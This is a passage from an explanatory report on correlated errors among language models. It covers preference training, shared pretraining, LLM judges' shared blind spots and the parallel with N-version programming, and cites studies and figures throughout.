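where r_true is how useful the answer really is. If raters didn't care about familiarity, α would be 0. The researchers estimated it at 0.57 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, a model from another company. Since the raters' taste matched both models' idea of typical text, it could push both in a similar direction.

With this reward, the exact solution raises each of the starting model's probabilities to the power γ = 1 + α/β and multiplies it by exp(r_true/β). If γ is 3, a model that told three equally good jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time before training will tell them 78%, 17% and 5% of the time afterward. In one of the researchers' examples, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee gave the same joke each time.

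A better reward model wouldn't remove the bias, because the bias is in the ratings. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that collecting more ratings doesn't remove it either.

A shared taste in jokes is harmless, but raters who don't check the facts may also reward common misconceptions because they are familiar. The HelpSteer test can't measure how often this happens because it compared only answers with equal correctness ratings.

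### A betting market of copies

The correlations of about 0.7 and 0.4 used as examples so far come from Begin and colleagues, who tested whether preference training makes errors more correlated. In their simulated betting market, traders buy shares in the answer they think is right, and the share price serves as the market's estimate of the probability that the answer is right.

Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each starting with $100, traded on 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. In each of three rounds, the copies took turns in random order. Each saw the current price, chose an answer and gave its confidence. If its confidence c was higher than the price p, it spent a fraction c − p of its wealth on that answer, capped at 95%. Wealth carried over between questions, so copies that had been right could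 bet more.

A formula set the prices. If traders have bought q₁ shares in one answer and q₂ in the other, the price of the first is

p₁ = exp(q₁/b) / (exp(q₁/b) + exp(q₂/b))

where b, here 100, controls how much money it takes to move the price. Both answers start at 50 cents. A trader who is 90% confident spends 40% of its $100, and this $40 pushes the price to about 66 cents.

The error correlation between honest traders was 0.696. Part of this may come from the market, since every trader saw prices the others had moved. When copies of the same model answered separately, the correlation was 0.588. Copies of three other small models, also answering separately, had correlations from 0.61 to 0.83.

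The researchers emphasise that their ten-trader market was right on 67.6% of questions, while a single copy was right on 70.2%. This shortfall is well within the error bars (±5.2 points for the market and ±1.7 for the single copy). Other runs with ten honest traders reached 68.0% and 70.4%, and the researchers also report the same 67.6% figure for a market with one malicious trader.

The lack of any gain is more informative. If ten independent traders were each right 70% of the time on every question, a simple majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. The market of copies was right 66% to 70% of the time, whether it had 5 traders or 40.

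### Before and after preference training

Begin and colleagues compared models before and after preference training to find out whether it caused the correlation. Some developers publish a model both after supervised tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers, and after preference training. The Allen Institute did this for Tülu 3, and a group at Princeton released a pair of 8-billion-parameter models that share the same supervised stage.

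The last column of the table gives the share of questions that two copies both get wrong. It is calculated as p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is the error rate (one minus the accuracy) and ρ is the correlation.

| Model | Stage | ρ between copies | Accuracy | Both copies wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 8B | Supervised tuning | 0.56 | 64.4% | 25% |
| | After DPO | 0.80 | 66.7% | 29% |
| Tülu 3, 70B | Supervised tuning | 0.47 | 67.9% | 20% |
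| | After DPO | 0.75 | 78.1% | 18% |
| Princeton, 8B | Supervised tuning | 0.18 | 54.3% | 25% |
| | After DPO | 0.64 | 58.8% | 32% |

The correlation rose sharply in all three cases, by far more than the error bars. This doesn't seem to be an effect of training in general, because a further stage of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks raised the smaller Tülu model's correlation by only 0.03. But the correlation was already 0.80, so that stage had less room to raise it.

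The Princeton pair had the largest rise in error correlation but is the weakest evidence. With two answers to choose from, guessing gives 50% accuracy, and the supervised model scored only 54.3%. Errors from guessing are uncorrelated, so DPO may have raised the correlation partly by turning random guesses into consistent ones. Begin and colleagues reply that the comparison is still sound because both models share the same supervised weights. Sharing weights rules out differences in earlier training, but not the effect of guessing. Begin and colleagues treat the Tülu results as their main estimates.

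In the 70-billion-parameter model, direct preference optimization (DPO) increased the correlation between two copies' errors. It also made the model more accurate, so the number of questions both copies got wrong fell slightly. But the copies became worse at checking each other's answers, because a second copy would repeat about 80% of the first copy's mistakes, up from about 64% before DPO.

This is a workshop paper, and the largest model it tested has 70 billion parameters. All its questions had two possible answers and came from a test of misconceptions, which models may have learned from the same web pages. It tested only DPO, so RLHF with a separate reward model may have a different effect.

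### More consistent with itself, or more like the others

The training comparison has a larger limitation, because it measures only copies of one model. If a model gave the same answer to a question every time, its copies would have an error correlation of 1, however different it was from every other model. A rise in correlation between copies may therefore mean only that the model's answers have become more consistent.

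A setting called temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. In Begin and colleagues' experiments, lowering it from 1.0 to 0.3, without any training, raised the correlation between Llama copies from 0.54 to 0.85, while accuracy hardly changed. That rise was larger than the one DPO produced in either Tülu model.

A model's answers can become more consistent while also becoming less like another model's. Suppose one model picks answer A over answer B 60% of the time and another picks it 40% of the time, so they agree 48% of the time. If each model only becomes more likely to pick the answer it already favours, with its probabilities raised to the power 5 and rescaled to sum to 1, the first picks A 88% of the time and the second 12%. They then agree only 21% of the time. A shared reward would instead push both models towards the same answer, but an experiment on copies of one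 model can't separate the two effects.

Other studies also find less variety within a model after preference training. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) used language models to simulate groups of people. They compared five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each pair made up of one model with preference training and one without. In one task, each simulated person was asked twice to name the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation". If people in a group really think differently, their answers should differ more from one another's than from their own earlier answers.

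On the researchers' measure of this gap, real people scored 15.8 and no model came close. Preference-trained models scored about 0.5 lower on average than their counterparts without that training. This average covers three of the five pairs, because the counterparts in the other two gave too many unusable answers. In a second task, simulated people judged, for example, whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Preference training lowered by 0.08 the estimated probability that a group held more than one idea of the same thing. For groups of real people, that probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. The two Gemma models were exceptions to the pattern.

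How much variety a model loses depends heavily on who trained it. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) sorted ten answers to each of 200 questions into groups with similar content. An untrained Qwen model's answers fell into 9.3 groups on average, and the trained version's into 3.6. Trained models from two other families kept more variety, with 7.3 groups for a Llama model and 7.9 for a Mistral one. The models differed in size, supervised tuning and preference training, so the gaps can't be attributed to any one of these. Still, the results make it unlikely that every company's training narrows its models to the same degree.

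### Similar answers from different companies

The best-known evidence that rival companies' models are alike comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference (University of Washington Allen School, 2026). The researchers collected 26,000 real requests with no single right answer and used 100 of them to compare more than 70 models. Each model answered each request 50 times. The researchers then converted the answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were.

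For the 25 models the paper describes in detail, the average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of iPhone cases. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores exaggerate the likeness, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Even answers that expressed different ideas typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. But pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so the shared topic and vocabulary don't explain all of the similarity.

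They also reread the original study's metaphors for time. A river appeared in 90% of them, so the models did strongly favour the same metaphor. But people have compared time to a river since ancient Greece, and nobody has collected human answers to the same requests to compare with the models' answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot, then dropped it because they suspected most of the hired writers had used AI.

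How alike models appear also depends on which features are measured. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on 25 features of their answers, from vocabulary to the use of lists. Models were very close in overall meaning but much further apart in wording, layout, and how they opened and closed their replies. Between the 2024 and 2026 releases, most of the features that changed became more uniform within a model but more different between models. Overall meaning was an exception, as models moved closer together on it. Meaning is the more relevant feature for shared errors, because two assistants can give the same bad advice in different words.

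None of this measures errors directly, because a metaphor can't be wrong. Jiang and colleagues also didn't compare models before and after preference training, and they leave open what makes the models' outputs similar.

### What else could make models alike

Pretraining is the strongest rival explanation. Companies train their base models on much the same web pages, so the models may already tend towards the same answers before preference training begins. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, followed Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, another Allen Institute model, through each stage of training. After supervised tuning alone, a model's answers to most requests already had an average similarity above 0.7. DPO and reinforcement learning raised it only a little.

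They then tried to change the metaphors favoured by a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, by tuning it on about 1,000 examples, including one that compared time to a sandwich. The model still compared time to a river in 48% of its metaphors and didn't pick up the sandwich. When they instead added an example of a metaphor the model already favoured, it used that metaphor far more often. Teaching it an implausible metaphor took five to seven repetitions. The researchers conclude that tuning mostly reveals and amplifies preferences the base model already has. This fits the formula for preference training, in which an answer that starts with almost no probability gains little.

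Their figure of 0.7 is less impressive than it looks, because Schaeffer and colleagues used the same embedding program and found about the same similarity between answers with different ideas. Their finding that DPO has a small effect and Begin and colleagues' finding of a large one in the same 8-billion-parameter Tülu model can both be right. A model may write much the same kind of answer before and after DPO, yet go from choosing the wrong option half the time to choosing it nearly every time.

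Models trained with the same reward can also differ in ways that the reward doesn't score. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes two closely matched models that were trained on different data at the end of pretraining. Both then received the same reinforcement learning on finding greatest common divisors, and both reached about 59% accuracy. Their rates of refusing harmful requests fell by different amounts, 17 percentage points for one and 6 for the other. Using DPO to make the models more helpful produced a similar split. So two companies with the same target may still produce models that fail on different harmful requests, if their ratings rarely cover such requests.

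Models may also become alike by learning from one another. Jiang and colleagues found that OpenAI's and Qwen's models were unusually similar even to models from other families, and suggested that shared data or AI-written text might be why. Outsiders can't check these explanations because the companies keep their training data secret. The effects of imitation are also hard to separate from those of preference training, because a developer who trains a model on GPT-4o's answers is copying answers that OpenAI's preference training has shaped. The preferences one company trains for can therefore spread to models from developers that never used its raters.

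Finally, models may make more similar mistakes because they are getting better. Suppose that 10 questions in 100 are too hard for any model. Two weak models each miss those 10 and a random 30 of the other 90, which gives an error correlation of 0.17. Two strong models each miss the same 10 and only 3 random others, which raises the correlation to 0.74 with no change in training targets.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes tend to become more similar as the models become more capable. This trend is steeper among models tuned to follow instructions than among base models, perhaps because developers tune them on similar examples. Such tuning includes supervised training as well as preference training, so the difference can't be attributed to preference training alone.

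Higher accuracy doesn't explain the result for the smaller Tülu model, though, because its accuracy rose by only 2.3 points after DPO while its correlation rose by 0.24. Most plausibly, pretraining largely determines which answers a model might give, and preference training makes it give one of them more consistently. It is still uncertain whether the ratings also lead rival companies' models to give the same wrong answer.

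### The missing experiment

Qiu and colleagues come closest to answering whether preference training makes systems alike. They compared the Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 models, which have different base models, at the same stages of training. The distance in meaning between the models' answers fell from 0.252 after supervised tuning to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. Training toward a common target could explain this drop, but so could each model becoming more consistent in its own answers. Across the 18 models in their main comparison, two answers from the same model were 0.101 apart on average, and two from different models were 0.176 apart. More than half of the distance between models therefore came from variation within each model's own answers, and reducing that variation would also reduce the distance between models.

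A proper test would extend the experiment suggested for opposed values from one base model to several developers' models. Researchers would tune copies of each in three ways: with supervised examples only, with one set of ratings, and with a second set that favours different answers. They would then compare errors across pairs:

| Pair of models | If shared ratings cause shared errors | If pretraining causes them |
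|---|---|---|
| Different base models, supervised tuning only | Low ρ | High ρ |
| Different base models, same ratings | High ρ | High ρ |
| Different base models, different ratings | Low ρ | High ρ |
| Same base model, different ratings | Low ρ | Highest ρ |

The two sets of ratings would have to differ on matters of fact, because a difference only in tone would test very little. Accountants and the general public, for example, would probably rate tax advice differently. The researchers should compare each model's most frequent answer, so that a model that just becomes more consistent doesn't look more like the others. They should also compare models of similar accuracy, because accuracy alone can change ρ, and repeat each training run to see how much the results vary by chance.

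Small models, like the seven that Ali and colleagues tuned on different groups' ratings, would be enough for a first attempt.

The size of the effect would matter as much as whether it exists. If using different ratings lowered the correlation between developers' models from 0.40 to 0.35, ten systems would be equivalent to 2.4 independent ones instead of 2.2, which would hardly justify changing the target. If it lowered the correlation to 0.10, they would be equivalent to 5.3.

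## Whether systems from different developers fail together

A hospital that buys a second AI system as a backup needs to know whether it will make the same mistakes as the first. Researchers can measure this by giving many models the same test and comparing their errors, even without knowing how each company trained its model. These studies find that models from different developers share mistakes more often than chance would predict. How much more often depends on how researchers define chance, and they disagree about the definition.

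### The same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models on two leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford University's Helm. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer.

| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
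| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, if models picked at random | 33% | 13% |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 60% | 42% |
| Pairs above the random rate | 97.5% | 100% |

The random rates differ because the Helm questions have four options and most of the Hugging Face questions have ten.

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. This differs from ρ, which depends on how often two models are wrong on the same questions. A user who compares the answers can see that something is amiss if they differ, but gets no such warning if they match.

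On Helm, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 2 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, other things being equal. Accuracy mattered much more. In the researchers' regression, the predicted rate of agreement on those questions was about 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if each model was one standard deviation more accurate. Two of the best models from rival companies would therefore agree more often when both were wrong than two average models from a single company. On Hugging Face, accuracy mattered less than sharing a developer or a design. The same gain in accuracy added about 5 points, while sharing a company added 7 and sharing a base architecture added 8.

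Some of the similarity between systems has no public explanation. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 both missed about 22% of the Helm questions, and on those they gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, yet Kim and colleagues knew of no stated connection between them. A customer would have gained almost nothing by buying one as a backup for the other.

The researchers also had 20 models from five companies rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and rated a quarter of the combinations by hand. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences between their ratings and the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Errors in the human ratings may account for part of this correlation. If a person rates a good résumé too low, every model that rates it correctly appears to have rated it too high.

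Kim and colleagues then simulated a market of 20 employers. Each employer used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been unrelated. Kim and colleagues point out that some of those applicants may have been unsuitable.

### Judges with the same blind spots

Goel, Strüber and colleagues use a broader measure of likeness in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They call it Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

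κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two models would pick the same option if each picked according to the probabilities it assigns. A model that assigns an option 51% probability and one that assigns it 49% therefore count as nearly alike. Chance agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree if each spread its mistakes evenly over the wrong options.

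Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 49% of questions and both would pick the same wrong option on 3% (0.3 × 0.3 × 1/3), so they would agree on 52%. If they actually agree on 76%, κ is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.5. A κ of 0 means the models agree as often as independent ones would, and a κ of 1 means they always agree.

Goel and colleagues used this measure to study models as judges. Nine judges marked the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it. More accurate models also tend to resemble a good judge, so the researchers controlled for accuracy, and the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large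 Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test.

Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, after the tendency of human recruiters to prefer candidates like themselves. But shared mistakes can cause the bias without any such preference, because a judge without an answer key will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found the pattern that this would produce. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially related models, and underrated more accurate ones, because a judge marks down correct answers that conflict with its own wrong ones. In preference training, a developer that uses another company's model as a rater may likewise reward the mistakes the two models share.

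Differences between models also seemed to help when one model taught another. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on the answers of smaller ones, in 12 pairings across 15 tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, which was higher than the 79.2% scored by the smaller models that taught them. The gains were greater on tasks where the two models were initially less similar. Goel and colleagues note that these are correlations. Testing whether similarity is the cause would require making one model less similar to another without making it worse, and nobody yet has a good way to do that.

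Using a panel of judges reduces the problem less than it would if the judges erred independently. Kohli found that nine judges from seven model families carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. In the formula for N_eff, this corresponds to a ρ of about 0.39, close to the 0.4 that Begin and colleagues measured between families. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten openly available judges were worth 3.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.2. Using different families, prompt styles or training seeds did not remove the shared errors.

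Ignoring the overlap can change a conclusion. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* repeatedly sampled 100 pairs of answers and tested whether the judges could tell the better answer in each pair from the worse. Counting every judge's vote as separate evidence gave a statistically significant result in 79% of the samples, compared with 52% when each pair was counted once.

### Easy questions and hard ones

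Goel and colleagues examined whether models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. They sorted 130 models into five bands of accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its band. Average similarity rose with each higher band on both tests they used.

But unrelated models can show this kind of similarity. Suppose two models answer 100 questions, 50 easy and 50 hard. Each model gets 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones right, and the two models' results on any given question are independent.

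| | Questions each model gets wrong | Questions both get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50 easy questions | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| 50 hard questions | 27.5 | 15.1 |
| All 100 | 30 | 15.2 |

Each model is 70% accurate. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 9 of 100 questions (0.3 × 0.3 × 100), but they are both wrong on about 15, only because some questions are harder than others. Their error correlation ρ is 0.30, and ten such models would have an N_eff of only 2.7.

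Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much of the reported likeness has this explanation. (Nikhil Garg was also an author of *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*.) They used item response theory, which psychologists developed for analysing exams. It gives the probability that model j gets item i right as

Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. This is their null model. If two models' results still correlate after the researchers subtract these predictions, the models agree more than their abilities and the difficulty of the questions would lead one to expect.

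They applied it to slightly larger sets of models from the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. Most pairs of models showed clear excess agreement under a null model that allowed for ability but treated all items as equally hard. When the null model also allowed for differences in item difficulty, most of the excess disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

Goel and colleagues discounted question difficulty as an explanation because models were only slightly more alike on harder questions. However, they were checking whether difficulty explained why more accurate models agree more. In the example above, the two models are independent within both the easy and the hard questions, so comparing them within each group would show no similarity. The excess agreement appears only when the groups are combined. Difficulty could therefore explain much of the overall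 agreement even if it does not explain the trend with accuracy.

Jo and colleagues also used "difficulty" in a broad sense. They treated every answer option as a separate item, so a wrong option that many models choose counts as difficult to avoid. Suppose every model has learned from the web that people can see the Great Wall of China from space. Under the null model, that wrong option is very difficult to avoid, so the shared mistake no longer counts as excess agreement. But a critic of monoculture would worry about exactly this kind of mistake.

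### What the null model may explain away

Jo and colleagues prove that a flexible enough null model can account for any pattern of agreement. With two models, every question is one of four kinds: both models get it right, both get it wrong, only the first gets it right, or only the second does. A null model with a category for each kind predicts every result perfectly, so no excess agreement remains, even if one model is a copy of the other. A finding of no excess agreement is therefore only as convincing as the null model used. Jo and colleagues recommend choosing the null model on theoretical grounds, by deciding in advance which causes of agreement should count as innocent.

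The result also depends on which models are in the sample, because researchers estimate a question's difficulty from how many models miss it. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found hardly any excess agreement, although those models probably share much of their design and training data. The analysis treated a question that all of them missed as hard. After the researchers added other companies' models, some of which got such questions right, they could detect the similarity among OpenAI's models.

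The researchers repeated the test with 57 small programs that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees and tend to make similar errors. When analysed alone, the forests looked independent. Their similarity became apparent as the researchers added programs of other types, which suggests that a monoculture is hardest to detect when it includes every system being compared.

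A single unusual model can also skew the results. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models that differences in overall skill did not explain. The largest was a preference for certain answer letters, which stayed with the letters when the options were reordered. This pattern depended on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and only a smaller pattern remained without that model.

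Jo and colleagues reach different conclusions about the two leaderboards. On Helm, a single scale of ability describes the models well. The models may make independent errors, or they may all be so alike that no model differs enough to reveal what they share. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. On Hugging Face, the models fall into two clusters that follow their origins, such as who contributed them and which family they belong to, rather than overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture exists there, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that coming from the same company made more difference on Hugging Face than on Helm.

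### The person with the hard question

In the example with 50 hard questions, both assistants are wrong on about 30% of the hard questions. A patient who asks both about a rare drug interaction, a hard question, faces that risk whichever null model is used to judge whether their agreement is excessive. The patient probably can't tell that the question is hard. If people mostly seek second opinions on hard questions, an average over all questions will overstate how reliable those second opinions are.

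Why the models fail together matters when deciding what to do about it. If difficulty is the only cause, the models' errors on a hard question are independent, and asking more models lowers the chance that all are wrong, from 55% with one model to 30% with two and 5% with five. If the models share a misconception, all five may give the same wrong answer as often as one does, and the person asking needs a source that doesn't share it, such as a pharmacist or a drug database. Either cause could produce a ρ of 0.30, so the error correlation alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

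### Telling from ordinary answers which models will fail together

A buyer would benefit from knowing in advance which pairs of models share errors. One obvious possible predictor is how similar the models' outputs are in meaning, which Jiang and colleagues measured in *Artificial Hivemind*. Tieman and Markou compared similarity of meaning with a measure based on file compression.

A compressor shortens a text by exploiting patterns it has already met. If two answers have patterns in common, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one of them. Where C is the compressed length, the distance between answers x and y is

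(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

If the answers take 400 and 500 bytes separately and 700 together, the distance is (700 − 400) / 500 = 0.6. If they have nothing in common and take 900 together, the distance is 1.

Two answers can also seem close because they use similar letters and punctuation. Tieman and Markou therefore shuffled the bytes (roughly, the characters) of each answer, measured the distances again, and kept only the part of the original distance that the shuffled versions didn't predict. This remainder reflects the order in which a model arranges its text. They treat it as a clue to the process that produced the text, though it doesn't reveal what happens inside a model. The correction was essential because without it, more distant models shared slightly more failures.

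They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. The models then took ten unrelated tests, five times each, in subjects such as mathematics and graduate-level science. For each of the 703 pairs, the researchers counted how often both models gave the same wrong answer, out of the occasions when at least one was wrong. They corrected for chance using each model's error rate and the tendency of the other 36 models to pick the same wrong option. The table shows the excess that remained:

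| | Most alike pairs | Least alike pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked by compression distance | 0.167 | 0.086 |
| Ranked by distance in meaning | 0.141 | 0.139 |

Pairs furthest apart on the compression measure had about half the excess shared error of the closest pairs. Excess shared error barely differed between pairs that were close in meaning and pairs that were far apart. With accuracy and distance in meaning held constant, the correlation between compression distance and shared error was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), and it was negative on all ten tests. The relationship is modest, accounting for about 5% of the remaining variation in how pairs rank. It was stronger on the hardest material, reaching −0.45 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

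The correction for chance accounts for tempting wrong options, but it uses each model's overall error rate, so differences in question difficulty can still inflate the excess. By the same calculation, the two independent models in the example with easy and hard questions would score about 0.06 if three wrong options were equally tempting, and 0.20 if only one was tempting. These differences in difficulty might therefore explain much of the excess in the table. They are less likely to explain the gap between close and distant pairs, because every pair answered the same questions and the gap persisted after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

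Tieman and Markou describe their evidence as observational. Two models that share an ancestor or much of their training text may write alike and make similar mistakes without the writing affecting the mistakes. If a developer taught its model to arrange sentences differently, the measured distance would increase, but the model might still make all the same mistakes. The measure could still help a buyer choose between existing models, since it requires only ordinary answers, not access to training data. Tieman and Markou leave for later work the question of whether a group of models chosen this way would be more reliable.

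### Errors in forecasting

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested models on forecasts rather than multiple-choice exams. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, whose outcomes were already known. He defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, which would make the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Removing 154 questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training left the correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78.

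The figure overstates how much the models share errors of judgement, because a surprising outcome adds to every forecaster's error. Suppose each question is as unpredictable as a coin toss, and two forecasters give forecasts that stray from 50% by about 20 points, independently of each other. Their errors, measured this way, would still have a correlation of 0.86. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors he says typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from a 2014 paper on other questions. A fair comparison would use people's forecasts on the same 568 questions.

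All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared mistake. Surprising outcomes in both directions should largely cancel out over hundreds of questions, so they are unlikely to explain overestimates that large in all three models.

Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had spread to people. He took 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and checked whether the community's forecasts had moved towards the models'. They had moved slightly in that direction, but also towards the truth, as forecasts tend to do when news comes in. After allowing for this, he found no significant movement towards the models' forecasts (an estimated 2.3% of the distance, p = 0.36).

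This is weak evidence that people are immune. If the true effect were as large as the estimate, the study would have had only a 23% chance of detecting it. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts were much more accurate than any of the models'. And Spiro took the later community forecast from soon after 1 February 2023, when people could consult the original ChatGPT but none of the three models whose forecasts he used to measure the pull.

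The influence may have run mainly from people to models. The subjects on which the Metaculus community leaned too far towards "yes" before ChatGPT's release were largely the ones on which the models later did the same. For example, both overestimated the chance of "yes" on technology questions by about 25 points. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing, though with only five subjects to compare, the match could be chance (p = 0.053). If he is right, a forecaster who asks a model for a second opinion may get an answer with the same bias as their own, and asking a rival company's model as well would probably not correct it.

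## Whether mixing different systems makes the whole more robust

Models from rival companies share many mistakes but not all, so a group of different models might still catch errors that a single model would miss. Engineers faced the same question decades ago, when they considered writing several versions of the same safety-critical program.

In N-version programming, N people or teams write separate programs to the same specification, and the system runs them side by side and acts on the majority's output. In the 1980s, Airbus used two programs to control the slats and flaps of the A310, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed. If three programs each failed once in 1,000 runs, and their failures were independent, two or more would fail together only about three times in a million runs.

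### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read radar data, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and checked the results against a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

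Each program was reliable on its own. Six never failed, the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, the expected number would have been about 127. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The programmers' backgrounds don't explain the shared faults. The ones that Knight and Leveson first examined all appeared in programs from both universities, and the student with the most experience of similar systems shared several faults with others. In one common fault, students forgot one of the two angles, 0 and 180 degrees, that three points can form when they lie on a straight line.

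Voting still helped a great deal. The average failure rate for groups of three programs was about 40 in a million, compared with 700 in a million for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for groups of three would have been about one in a million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than thirty.

The error correlation behind this averaged only about 0.02, compared with about 0.4 between families of language models. When failures are rare, independent programs almost never fail together, so even a slight correlation accounts for nearly all the joint failures.

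### Shared hard cases and a shared specification

The experiment angered supporters of N-version programming, led by Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA. He and his former students argued that the program was small and that the classroom programmers who wrote it had used casual methods and tested it too little. In their own later project, they had removed 82 faults before acceptance testing and found only one identical pair among them.

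In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (around 1990), Knight and Leveson wrote that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They added that counting identical faults doesn't show whether programs fail together, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. They said the UCLA team had never tested whether failures were independent. A NASA-led study of 20 programs, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, did test this and also found that failures were not independent.

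Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence didn't hold for their problem, not that N-version programming was useless. They were worried about systems that need extreme reliability, such as airliners, where the standard for critical failures is about one in a billion hours (more than 100,000 years). Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at that level.

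The programs may have failed together because parts of the problem were hard for everyone. When Knight and Leveson asked the students what had given them most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Testing may also remove the faults that only one programmer makes and leave the shared ones. Preference training could do something similar if raters catch scattered mistakes but miss common ones. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to reduce the faults that cause joint failures.

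Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which they had corrected after an earlier experiment. But their test could not have revealed a mistake in it, because the program they used to check the others followed it too. If the specification had described a threat wrongly, all 28 programs could have agreed on the wrong decision, and the test would have recorded no failure.

Comparing AI systems that faithfully follow the same preference target won't expose mistakes in the target, just as comparing programs that faithfully follow the same specification won't expose mistakes in the specification. Rewording the target doesn't help much either. One UCLA experiment used specifications in three different languages, but Knight and Leveson noted that the same person had written all three.

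Writing a program several times also used to be expensive. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats the Knight and Leveson experiment with 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, and reports that agents can now produce enough versions cheaply. This removes the objection that the method costs too much, but not the objection that the versions share faults.

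### Three ways to make traders differ

Begin and colleagues tried three ways to make language models' errors less correlated. They mixed two model families, Llama and Qwen. They gave ten copies of Llama different roles, such as a sceptic, a domain expert and a Bayesian, who updates probabilities as evidence comes in. They also ran ten copies at different temperatures, so that some chose their words more randomly than others.

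| Change | Error correlation ρ | Accuracy of the market |
|---|---|---|
| Different model families | 0.68 → 0.40 | Not reported |
| Different roles | 0.60 → 0.44 | 70.4% → 73.2% |
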